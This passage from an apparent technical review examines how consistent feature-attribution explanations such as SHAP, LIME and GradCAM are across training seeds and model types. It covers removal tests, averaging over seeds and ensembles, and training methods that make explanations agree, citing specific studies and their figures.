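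The amount of noise depends on the data, so researchers need to measure it each time. In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, SHAP gave almost the same scores in every run on two of the datasets. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) describes a similar precaution, which is to compute the original model's scores twice before comparing them with the scores of networks with randomised weights.

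Agreement between runs does not rule out a systematic error. When Hwang and colleagues replaced the random background rows with a few cluster centres, each representing a group of similar rows, the runs agreed much more. But the top three features often differed from those found using the full training data as background. For decision trees on the large credit dataset, 89 per cent of comparisons exceeded the study's threshold for disagreement, against 6 per cent with random rows. Hwang and colleagues point out that cluster centres change the quantity that SHAP estimates, so the difference is not simply an error. Still, someone who compared the methods only by agreement between runs would have preferred the one further from the full-data result.

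### Models with known answers

To find systematic errors, researchers need a model whose relevant features they already know, and a linear model is the simplest case. If feature $j$ has weight $w_j$ and average value $\bar x_j$, its exact marginal SHAP score is $w_j(x_j - \bar x_j)$. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (Balfaqih and Arief, 2026) used this formula to check its version of KernelSHAP on a logistic regression. The estimated and exact scores had a correlation of 1.000, so estimation error cannot explain why the logistic regression's explanations varied between training runs. The check is weaker evidence about neural networks, where features can interact.

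Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, built neural networks by hand instead of training them. One network, with 17 layers and about 675,000 weights, counted the pixels of several colours in an image and named the most common colour, so Zhang and colleagues knew exactly which pixels mattered and whether each counted for or against the answer. Integrated Gradients failed their test with the usual black baseline but passed when the baseline matched the image's very dark grey background. DeepSHAP found the right pixels but often gave them the wrong sign, a fault that a top-k set ranked by magnitude would hide.

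Networks like these could also test consistency directly. A researcher could build one pair that uses the same features and another that uses different ones. A good method should give a high overlap for the first pair and a low one for the second. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, however, that their networks do not fully resemble trained ones.

A compromise is to train ordinary networks on synthetic data with planted features. This tests the attribution method only if the networks use the planted features. Zhang and colleagues trained a network on images with relevant objects in the centre and at the edge. It reached 100 per cent training accuracy but used only the objects at the edge. An attribution map that left out the central objects would be correct, but anyone grading it against the planted features would blame the method.

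Planting a single clue avoids this problem. With Loncour and colleagues' "John" and "James" sentences, for instance, a model had to use the name to be perfectly accurate, so any map that ranked another word first would be wrong. With two interchangeable clues, the researcher doesn't know whether a network uses one, the other or both.

### Removing one model's features from another model's input

Real tasks rarely have a single clue, but researchers can still test whether the features in one network's explanation matter to another. Suppose networks A and B give an input the same label, but their top-k feature sets differ. The researcher removes B's top-k features from the input and records how much confidence B loses in the label, then restores the input, removes A's top-k features instead, and records B's loss again. Removing k random features gives a baseline.

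The numbers below are invented. In each case, B starts with 90 per cent confidence, k is 3, and the two top-k sets share no features. The losses are in percentage points.

| Case | B's own top 3 removed | A's top 3 removed | Three random features removed | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 8 | 5 | B relies on its own set and hardly on A's |
| 2 | 45 | 43 | 5 | B relies on both sets |
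| 3 | 10 | 44 | 5 | The method has described B badly |
| 4 | 6 | 5 | 5 | Both maps missed what matters to B, or other features made up for the loss |

Let $L_B(A)$ be B's loss when A's features are removed, and define $L_B(B)$ and $L_B(\text{random})$ in the same way. A single ratio then summarises the comparison:

$$T_{A \to B} = \frac{L_B(A) - L_B(\text{random})}{L_B(B) - L_B(\text{random})}$$

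The ratio is 3/40 (0.08) in case 1, 38/40 (0.95) in case 2, and 39/5 (7.8) in case 3. In case 4, the denominator is too close to zero for the ratio to mean much.

Case 1 suggests that the low overlap comes from the models, but only if the reverse test gives a similar result. If A also loses little without B's features and a lot without its own, each map describes its own network and the networks differ. If A loses more without B's features than without its own, the attribution method has produced a poor explanation of A.

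In case 2, six features matter about equally to B, so a list of three must omit half of them. Tiny differences in score may decide which ones are omitted, so the low overlap may reflect the choice of k more than the method or the models. Repeating the comparison with k = 6 would show whether the two sets overlap more.

When the sets share some features, removing only those unique to each set gives a better comparison. Otherwise, the shared features add to both losses and make the sets' effects look more similar than they are.

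Beating a random baseline is not enough to show that a relevance map describes the network being tested. *Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic* (2025) reports a related experiment that hid image patches in order of relevance and recorded the effect on one image classifier's predictions. Maps that SHAP had computed for a separate network still beat random maps on every dataset. This can happen because two networks trained for the same task will often respond to some of the same patches. The paper therefore treats faithfulness as a property of an explanation and a model together.

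### Where removal tests go wrong

Removal tests feed a network inputs unlike any it has trained on. Greying out part of a photograph may change the prediction because the grey area is unfamiliar, regardless of what it covers. Zhang and colleagues simulated this by adding connections to their hand-built network that made it respond unpredictably to unfamiliar colours. They then ranked attribution methods with removal tests and compared the results with the correct ranking, which they knew from the network's design.

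Without the added connections, the ranking of methods produced by a test that removes the most relevant pixels had a correlation of 0.61 with the correct ranking. With them, the correlation fell to 0.47. For a test that inserts the most relevant pixels into an empty image, it fell from 0.42 to 0.02. Neither test ranked the methods very accurately, even on the network without the added connections.

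Like occlusion, removal tests can also miss the importance of interchangeable features. Suppose a film review contains both *superb* and *brilliant*, and either word is enough for both networks to call it positive. If A's map ranks *superb* first and B's ranks *brilliant* first, removing only one of the words gives a result like case 4. Removing both would show that they matter.

Keeping only the top features would reveal it too. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) distinguishes comprehensiveness, the loss when the top features are removed, from sufficiency, the loss when only they remain. In this example, each word is sufficient for both networks, so the networks behave alike and only the explanations differ. But a one-word review is an even stranger input than a review with its top words removed.

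Making the inputs more realistic does not always help. The earlier models each relied on a different copy of the same feature. A realistic test would replace the removed copy with a value that fits the other copy, which restores the original value. Neither model's output would change, so the test could not tell the models apart.

### Stability and faithfulness in the freight study

Balfaqih and Arief measured both stability and faithfulness. Their models used 47 features to predict whether shipments of HIV medicines and other health supplies travelled by air rather than by truck or ship. They trained six models (a logistic regression, two ensembles of decision trees and three neural networks) and calculated SHAP scores in 20 replications, which gave 190 pairs of replications for each model. They ranked features by their average SHAP magnitude over 100 shipments.

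Which model was most stable depended on the measure. Over all 47 features, the logistic regression had an average rank correlation of 0.917, compared with 0.76 to 0.79 for the tree ensembles. But the trees' top five features were very stable, with an average Jaccard similarity of 0.76 for one ensemble and 0.80 for the other. Most of their reordering was among features that barely mattered. One small neural network had a top-five similarity of only 0.38, so two replications typically shared two or three of their top five features.

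To test faithfulness, Balfaqih and Arief replaced each model's top features with their averages in the training data. Replacing five features changed the predicted probability of air transport by an average of 18.3 percentage points for features selected with SHAP, 16.3 for those selected with LIME and 4.7 for those selected at random. With SHAP, the average change was at least 14.0 points for every model, while replacing random features never produced an average change above 7.2.

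Both the stable and the unstable rankings were therefore faithful by this test. The small network's leading features kept changing between replications, but in each replication the features that SHAP selected mattered to the network far more than random ones. Anyone who trusted only the stable rankings would have rejected some that passed the test.

Replacing features with their averages was a weakness of the test, because 43 of the 47 features were yes-or-no indicators. About one shipment in eight went to Nigeria, so "removing" the Nigeria indicator set it to about one-eighth, when a real shipment would have 0 or 1. Balfaqih and Arief repeated the test with values drawn at random from the training data. This kept every indicator at 0 or 1, though it could still give a shipment two destinations, and the results were similar (19.3 points for SHAP against 5.9 for random removal).

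Balfaqih and Arief conclude that the disagreement between different models reflects real differences and not artefacts of the explanation method. Their test supports this only in part. It shows that each model's top features matter to that model, but they did not remove one model's features from another's input, so a case like case 2 remains possible. Each replication also used a new split of the data, so the split as well as the seed could have caused the small network's instability. SHAP's background consisted of 25 cluster centres, and in experiments by Hwang and colleagues this kind of background made runs more alike.

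### Changing the type of model

Comparing types of model can separate the effect of the model from that of the attribution method only if the attribution method stays the same. Kumar, Koshiyama and colleagues (2023) changed both the model type and the attribution method in an earlier Bank of England study, *Deep learning model fragility and implications for financial stability and regulation*. They trained deep networks to predict default among 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan, varying the seed along with settings such as the learning rate and the size of the hidden layers. They compared DeepSHAP explanations of these networks with the coefficients of logistic regressions.

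The logistic regressions' coefficients hardly changed, whereas the networks' SHAP explanations varied widely. The most recent repayment status ranked as the most important variable in 34 per cent of the networks, and the customer's sex ranked first in 9 per cent. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the instability could come from the networks or from SHAP. They could have kept the attribution method constant by applying SHAP to the logistic regressions too, as Balfaqih and Arief did. Even then, a stable result for logistic regression would be unsurprising, because its training has one best solution, as it does for the kernel methods in Watson and colleagues' study.

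The networks may also have learned little that an attribution method could explain. Kumar and colleagues kept those with an accuracy above 78 per cent, but 77.9 per cent of customers did not default, so a model that always predicted "no default" would have nearly reached that threshold.

Networks' predictions can be compared without using an attribution method. Kumar and colleagues estimated that a different seed lowered the similarity of two networks' predictions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, so the networks themselves must have differed. Apicella and colleagues also found that varying the starting weights increased disagreement in both predictions and explanations. These results make it more likely that differences between the networks cause some of the low overlap between explanations, but they don't show how much.

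Thackshanaramana B ran more controls in the 2026 study of equally accurate models of different types. Across 93,510 comparisons, the average rank correlation was 0.676 between two tree-based models and 0.415 between a tree-based model and a logistic regression. Rerunning the method on the same model produced a variance of 0.000 for TreeSHAP, an exact version of SHAP for trees, and 0.007 for KernelSHAP. The variance between models was 0.145, so sampling noise explains very little of the disagreement.

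A systematic difference between attribution methods could explain more, because the trees' scores came from TreeSHAP and the logistic regression's from KernelSHAP. When Thackshanaramana B used LIME for both model types on five of the datasets, the gap in correlation fell from 0.261 to 0.078. Thackshanaramana B attributes this to LIME's linear approximations, which make different models look more alike. Using two versions of SHAP could also have widened the original gap. Either way, the size of the gap depends partly on the attribution method.

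Another control kept the training data fixed and changed only the seed of XGBoost, a program that builds tree-based models. The explanations had a correlation of exactly 1.000 across seeds, and Thackshanaramana B concludes from this that training variation explains nothing. But XGBoost makes almost no random choices at its default settings, so changing the seed probably produced the same model. Caraker and colleagues did train their trees on random samples of the data, and the feature rankings changed with the seed.

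The conclusion doesn't extend to neural networks. Pairs of neural networks had an average correlation of 0.552, barely above the 0.509 for pairs of a neural network and a model of another type. Thackshanaramana B suspects that random initialisation and training order are responsible, and acknowledges that the paper's theory doesn't explain this result.

Re Depaolini and Hasson compared how well explanation maps agreed within and between architectures. Their image-authenticity networks had ten small heads on each of six frozen encoders, which gave 45 pairs to compare per architecture. Within an architecture, average correlations were 0.78 to 0.99 for GradCAM maps and 0.76 to 0.88 for LIME maps. Between architectures, agreement was generally weak with both methods. With a third method, which masks small patches of the image, it was close to zero except between two closely related networks,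 VGG16 and VGG19.

The high agreement within architectures partly results from the design. GradCAM computes a weighted sum of the encoder's feature maps. A frozen encoder produces the same feature maps for every head, so only the weights in the sum can change. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of retraining the head on a new data split, and cannot show how much the explanations would change if the encoder changed too. Re Depaolini and Hasson also did not check whether the maps would change if the model's weights were random.

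It is harder to tell whether the networks or the methods caused the weak agreement between architectures. Re Depaolini and Hasson averaged each architecture's ten GradCAM or LIME maps before comparing architectures, so variation between individual heads is an unlikely cause. But GradCAM uses a different layer in each architecture, sometimes at a different resolution, and LIME's linear models reproduced the networks' outputs only moderately well. Three quite different methods all showed weak agreement, which suggests that the networks do differ, but all three could have exaggerated the difference.

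The VGG networks' predictions are evidence that the models themselves differed from the others. People tend to find high-quality images more authentic, so a network can predict the authenticity of images fairly well from their quality. After Re Depaolini and Hasson removed the influence of quality, the predictions of the two VGG networks had almost no correlation with people's authenticity ratings (0.01 and 0.03), while those of the other four still had correlations of 0.15 to 0.24. The VGG networks' GradCAM maps also differed from those of the others, as one would expect if the VGG networks had learned to predict quality instead.

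## Can explanations be made more consistent, and at what cost?

Researchers can make explanations much more consistent by combining many networks or by changing how they train each one. But an explanation of many networks may be wrong about the one in use, and changes to training can reduce accuracy.

### Averaging relevance maps over seeds

The simplest approach is to train $n$ networks with different seeds, explain the same input with each, and average the relevance maps. Let $a_s$ be one feature's score in the network with seed $s$, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of that score across seeds. The seeds are independent, so the variance of the average is

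$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n} a_s\Big) = \frac{n\sigma^2}{n^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

and its standard deviation is $\sigma/\sqrt n$. Averaging four networks halves the error of one, and it takes 100 to reduce it to a tenth. The error here is the distance from the map that an average over all possible seeds would give, which may itself be a poor explanation.

Using this rule, Woerl and colleagues calculate that averaging over 30 networks raises the signal-to-noise ratio 5.5-fold, and averaging over 50 raises it sevenfold. For the gradients of ResNet18 on Imagenette, averaging over 30 networks would raise the ratio from 0.59 to about 3.2. The expected cosine similarity is about 0.26 between two single networks, and would be about 0.91 between two averages over separate sets of 30 networks.

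They add that averaging 30 networks lifts all their ratios well above 1, but this is probably too optimistic for the lowest, which was 0.252 for SHAP with VGG19 on CIFAR-10. Part of that ratio is noise that remained because 30 maps were too few to cancel it. Without the noise, the ratio is about $\sqrt{0.252^2 - 1/30}$, or 0.17, and averaging 30 networks would raise it only to about 0.95.

Averaging explanations across networks removed differences that could mislead a reader. For a photograph of a golf ball, single networks highlighted areas with almost no overlap, but the average stabilised after a few networks. Woerl and colleagues also generated images that maximised the score for a class. Images generated using 20 networks together were often cleaner than those from one network and seemed to show the features of the class more completely.

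Averaging explanations over seeds does not remove the effects of the architecture, the training settings or the dataset, nor any systematic fault in the attribution method. If gradients miss an important feature because the output has levelled off, they may miss it in every network, in which case the average will miss it too.

### What the average explains

For gradients, Integrated Gradients and SHAP, averaging the networks' maps gives exactly the map of the ensemble, the model that averages the networks' class scores. This is because the derivative of an average is the average of the derivatives, and Shapley values average in the same way. It holds only if the relevance scores keep their signs and are computed with the same baseline. For example, a feature that scores 0.4 in one network and −0.4 in another scores 0 in the ensemble, but averaging the magnitudes would give 0.4.

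A hospital that uses an ensemble of networks for its predictions can rely on the average of their attribution maps as much as on the attribution method itself. If it uses only one of the networks, the average map may assign relevance to features that this network does not use.

In the earlier example, models A and B each use one of two identical features, and their average scores for the input (1, 1) are (1/4, 1/4). These averages are wrong for A, which ignores $x_2$, but right for the ensemble, whose output falls from 1 to 1/2 when $x_2$ changes from 1 to 0.

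Averaging also does not settle which feature ranks first. If each seed is equally likely to produce A or B, an ensemble of 25 networks ranks $x_1$ first when at least 13 of them are A, and $x_2$ first otherwise. Two separately trained ensembles would therefore agree on the top feature only half the time, and using a larger odd number of networks would not help.

Caraker and colleagues deal with this by reporting ties. Their method, DASH, averages SHAP magnitudes over many models, mainly gradient-boosted trees. For each pair of features, they divide the average difference in importance by its standard error:

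$$Z = \frac{|\bar\Delta|}{\hat\sigma/\sqrt M}$$

Here $\hat\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the difference across the $M$ models. If Z is below 1.96, the order counts as unstable. With 13 copies of A and 12 of B, Z is about 0.2.

For features that differ in importance, they recommend at least $2.71\,\sigma^2/\Delta^2$ models, where $\Delta$ is the true difference. The constant is the square of 1.645, so if scores are roughly normal, the average over that minimum number of models would still reverse the order about 5 per cent of the time. If the difference is half a standard deviation, 11 models are enough. For exact duplicates the difference is zero, so no number of models is enough. They also advise that 25 models generally bring reversals below 1 per cent, but this holds only if the features differ by about 0.47 standard deviations or more.

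### Reproducible lists of different genes

Averaging can also change which features rank highest. Zhao, Shao and Asmann (2022), in *Assessment and Optimization of Explainable Machine Learning Models Applied to Transcriptomic Data*, trained networks to recognise 82 types of normal tissue, tumour and cell line from the activity of 19,241 genes. Median accuracy was 97.8 per cent for networks with one hidden layer and 97.2 per cent for convolutional networks. In both kinds of network, the top 100 genes overlapped little between individual networks.

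With one hidden layer, averaging over networks raised the overlap above 90 per cent for most attribution methods, and the genes stayed largely the same. Many of them made biological sense. With four of the methods, about 70 per cent of the top genes for liver samples were especially active in particular tissues.

Averaging also made the lists from the convolutional networks much more reproducible, but the genes on them did not overlap with the top genes from single convolutional networks or from the simpler networks. With most methods, fewer than 10 per cent of these genes were tissue-specific, and a search for shared biological functions found none.

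A small example shows how an average can promote a feature that no network ranks first:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Network B | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Network C | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Something similar may have happened here, since Zhao and colleagues found that the top genes differed widely between convolutional networks. A gene with a modest score in every network could then rank above genes with high scores in only a few. Such a gene might be a weak but real signal or an artefact of the method, and we cannot tell which from the high overlap.

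The overlap may also be somewhat inflated. To test averages of 20 networks, Zhao and colleagues drew each group at random from the same 60 networks, so two groups would share about seven on average.

### When combining explanations helps

A theory of voting offers some guidance on when to combine explanations. Xu, Anguita and colleagues, in *Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations*, a paper from April 2026, treat each explanation as a noisy copy of one correct ranking $\pi^*$ of image patches. Voting methods can recover that ranking if the explanations are independent and if a ranking $\pi$ becomes exponentially less likely the further it is from the correct one:

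$$P(\pi \mid \pi^*) \propto e^{-\gamma\, d(\pi,\,\pi^*)}$$

The distance between the rankings is $d$, and a larger $\gamma$ means less noise.

Combining explanations from networks trained on separate parts of a dataset gave much the same results as combining explanations from networks trained on the same data, so independence between the networks mattered little. This is encouraging for averaging explanations over random seeds, where the networks usually share all their training data.

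The noise model mattered much more, although the evidence comes from combining ten attribution methods on one network, not from comparing networks trained with different seeds. Xu and colleagues hid the 20 patches each explanation ranked highest and measured how well the network still classified the images. A lower score means the explanation found more important patches.

| Explanation | ImageNet | DermaMNIST (skin images) |
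|---|---|---|
| Best single method | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| Simple average of all methods | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| Borda count, all methods | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| Borda count, selected methods | 0.31 | 0.49 |

A Borda count gives each patch points for its place in each ranking. In the last row, Xu and colleagues kept only top explanations that fitted the noise model. The simple average was worse than the best single method on both datasets, but the selective vote was better. Some of that gain may come from dropping poor methods. On a related measure, which tracks changes in the predicted class, the best single method beat every ensemble on ImageNet.

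The noise model assumes one correct ranking with errors scattered around it. This assumption fails for Models A and B, because their rankings form two groups, each correct for its own model. Anyone averaging over seeds should therefore check for groups first and, if there are any, average within each group.

### Ensembles of nearby and distant networks

Training dozens of networks takes a lot of computation, so Ley, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling*, looked for ways to get more consistent explanations from only a few. They trained 1,000 networks for each of five financial datasets, changing only the starting weights, and compared 50 ensembles that had no networks in common.

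One method makes several copies of each trained network, adds a little random noise to the weights or biases of one layer, and averages the copies' outputs. Another finds a curve between the weights of two trained networks along which the loss stays almost constant, and adds networks from that curve to the ensemble. A third combines the two.

The table gives the share of the top five features by SmoothGrad that two models shared with matching signs. Each ensemble started from four trained networks. The chance column gives the overlap expected between random sets, ignoring signs.

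| Dataset | Features | Chance | Single networks | Ordinary ensembles | Combined method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC (home equity loans) | 23 | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| German Credit | 70 | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Adult Income | 6 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Default Credit | 90 | 0.06 | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 10 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

Most of the gain came from using four networks instead of one. The high figures for Adult Income mean little, because chance alone gives 0.83.

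A stricter measure counts only cases where all five features and their signs match. For gradient saliency on HELOC, single networks almost never produced such a match. Ordinary ensembles needed 12 networks to produce one for about 40 per cent of applicants, whereas the combined method needed two. On Give Me Some Credit, ordinary ensembles of up to 20 networks raised the median from 50 to 95 per cent.

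Ley and colleagues chose the amount of noise that raised similarity most without lowering accuracy by more than one percentage point. They needed that limit because similarity could keep rising as accuracy fell. Within it, the ensembles were about as accurate as ordinary ones. Their main drawback is that every prediction requires running all the networks, including the altered copies. The gains apply only to lenders that use the ensemble to make decisions.

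### Averaging parameters instead of maps

If an ensemble's networks had different starting weights, researchers usually can't save computation by averaging the trained weights into a single network. The networks' hidden units may be in different orders, and averaging then mixes unrelated units.

Uçar and Hajiramezanali (2022), in *Parameter Averaging for Feature Ranking*, found that averaging parameters across training runs can work for a small part of a model. In their method, XTab, a shallow network called a mask gives each feature a weight before the data reach the classifier. They trained the whole model several times with different seeds, averaged the parameters of the masks, and ranked the features by the weights from the averaged mask.

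One test of XTab used artificial data with ten features, three of which mattered, in a known order of importance. XTab ranked the three correctly in all ten runs, and gradient saliency did so in five. Among methods that select or mask features, TabNet did so in four runs, INVASE in three and L2X in none.

The difference between XTab and the other methods is smaller than it looks. All of the others except TabNet found the right three features every time and only mixed up their order, so their top-3 overlap was 1. Each XTab run also averaged several trained masks, while each run of the other methods trained only one model. A fairer test would average the other methods over the same number of seeds.

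XTab also has a problem with faithfulness. The averaged mask has a higher loss than the individual ones, partly because it gives more weight to irrelevant features. Uçar and Hajiramezanali therefore train the model again, combining the averaged mask with a new one to recover any lost accuracy. The final classifier uses both masks, but the ranking comes only from the averaged one. They also report that averaging works less well for deeper masks, and that explanations of individual cases lean towards features that matter across the whole dataset.

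### Limiting how fast the output can change

A different approach is to restrict the network itself. A function $f$ is 1-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than its input:

$$|f(x_1) - f(x_2)| \le |x_1 - x_2|$$

This limits the size of the gradients, so small changes to an image can't cause large jumps in the output.

Fel and colleagues compared 1-Lipschitz networks with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using their ReCo score, which is high when explanations agree for matching predictions and differ for conflicting ones.

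| Method | ResNet-18 | 1-Lipschitz |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| RISE | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| GradCAM | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| GradCAM++ | 0.49 | 0.24 |

Methods based on input gradients gained the most, as one might expect, since a 1-Lipschitz network limits those gradients. MeGe, which measures only agreement, also rose for every method except GradCAM++, a variant of GradCAM. Unlike an ensemble, a 1-Lipschitz network can give a more consistent explanation of the single model in use.

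It is unclear how much the restriction reduces accuracy. All the networks in the comparison were about 78 per cent accurate, whereas those of Apicella and colleagues averaged about 86 per cent on the same dataset. The restriction might reduce accuracy more at that level. The networks in the comparison were also trained on different parts of the data, so the gains in consistency are not specific to changes of seed.

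### Training networks towards shared explanations

Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2022), in *Using model explanations to guide deep learning models towards consistent explanations*, made agreement across seeds part of the training objective. Each of their ensembles contains ten sub-models with different seeds or data orders. A further small network, the discriminator, learns to tell which sub-model an explanation came from. The sub-models learn to classify correctly and to fool the discriminator, by minimising

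$$\sum_i \Big[\mathrm{CE}\big(m_i(x),\,y\big) - \beta\,\mathrm{CE}\big(D(E_i(x)),\,i\big)\Big]$$

where CE is the cross-entropy error, $m_i$ a sub-model, $E_i$ its explanation and $D$ the discriminator. The weight $\beta$ sets how much agreement counts. The final prediction is the average over sub-models.

The results below use the separability measure from their 2021 study, where 1 means that two models' explanations are indistinguishable. Performance is accuracy in per cent, except for hospital mortality, where it is the AUROC times 100.

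| Task | Consistency, single networks | Consistency, new ensembles | Performance, single networks | Performance, new ensembles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.12 | 0.45 | 91.8 | 87.4 |
| Diabetes | 0.59 | 0.94 | 83.1 | 72.3 |
| DNA type | 0.34 | 0.56 | 99.2 | 97.9 |
| Kingdom of organism | 0.22 | 0.29 | 85.3 | 89.1 |
| Hospital mortality | 0.02 | 0.10 | 78.0 | 77.3 |

Accuracy for diabetes fell by almost 11 points, which makes it hard to accept Watson and colleagues' view that the loss of performance is slight and worth the gain in consistency. Their headline improvement of 315 per cent is for hospital mortality, where consistency rose only to 0.10. At that level, a classifier can still identify the source of an explanation about 95 per cent of the time.

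The separability measure also closely resembles the training objective, so it is likely to overstate the method's benefit. When Watson and colleagues checked it with a measure based on the statistical distance between the two sets of explanations, the improvement on these five tasks was only 5 to 21 per cent.

Most of the benefit depends on keeping the ensemble. When Watson and colleagues picked one sub-model at random from each ensemble, its explanations were less consistent than those of ordinary networks on five of six tasks, including a regression task. The sub-models evidently still relied on different features. Averaging the sub-models' weights preserved a gain on all six tasks, but only if they first averaged each sub-model's weights over its last ten saved versions.

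### Rewarding agreement between attribution methods

Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, also trained for agreement, but between attribution methods applied to the same network. Their consensus loss is lower when gradient saliency and Integrated Gradients give similar scores. It does not compare networks with different seeds, so their results are not evidence of consistency across seeds.

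On data about house prices in California, the training raised the share of feature pairs that the two methods ranked in the same order from 87 to 96 per cent. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, which were not used in the training, also rose, from 56 to 79 per cent. In one experiment on electricity data, the training lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points.

The networks became closer to linear, which makes sense because Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a path, and a linear function has the same gradient everywhere. But linearity does not fully explain the gain, because weight decay, a penalty on large weights, also made networks more linear and barely improved agreement.

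Training a network to increase any agreement score makes that score weaker evidence that the network's explanations are accurate. If two explanation methods agree in 80 per cent of cases where they describe a network well and 20 per cent of cases where they describe it badly, agreement is four times as common among good descriptions as among bad ones. If training raises these figures to 95 and 90 per cent, agreement is much more common but hardly distinguishes good descriptions from bad ones. The same applies to training for agreement across seeds. Networks that gave the same output for every input would have SHAP scores of zero for every feature, so their explanations would match perfectly across seeds.

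Schwarzschild and colleagues anticipated this objection and tested whether their explanations had become uninformative. They added random "junk" features to the data and counted how often at least one appeared in the top five features. For LIME on the electricity data, this happened 11.8 per cent of the time with ordinary training and 9.1 per cent with the consensus loss, compared with more than 98 per cent for a random ranking. For SmoothGrad on the bank marketing data, the consensus loss reduced the rate from 43.1 per cent to less than 1 per cent.

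This is good evidence against the worst case, in which the methods agree on nonsense. It is weaker evidence of faithfulness, because a method could leave out the junk and still rank the real features wrongly. The drop for SmoothGrad might also mean that the network had stopped responding to junk, which would be an improvement in the network rather than the explanation. A more direct test of faithfulness would be to remove the top features from the input and compare the effect with and without the consensus loss.

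### What to report beside an averaged map

An average score can hide large differences between networks. Suppose that a score above 0.2 is enough to enter the top k:

| | Feature P | Feature Q |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 0.25 in every network | 0.5 in half of the networks, 0 in the rest |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Standard deviation | 0 | 0.25 |
| Share of networks with the feature in the top k | 100% | 50% |

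An averaged map would show P and Q as equally relevant, although half of the networks ignore Q. Apicella and colleagues recommend counting how often each feature enters the top k, which would reveal this, as would the standard deviation of each score. The standard error can't replace these measures because it shows only how precise the average is. With 100 networks, Q's average score of 0.25 has a standard error of only 0.025, even though no network gives Q that score.

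A network's own explanation still matters when it is the only network in use. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026), which concerns boosted trees, recommends recording the deployed model's ranking beside the average one, along with a measure of each feature's instability. If the deployed model were one of those that ignore Q, its own ranking would show this, while the average would still rank Q equal to P. The paper also recommends reporting correlated features as a group instead of ranking them individually.
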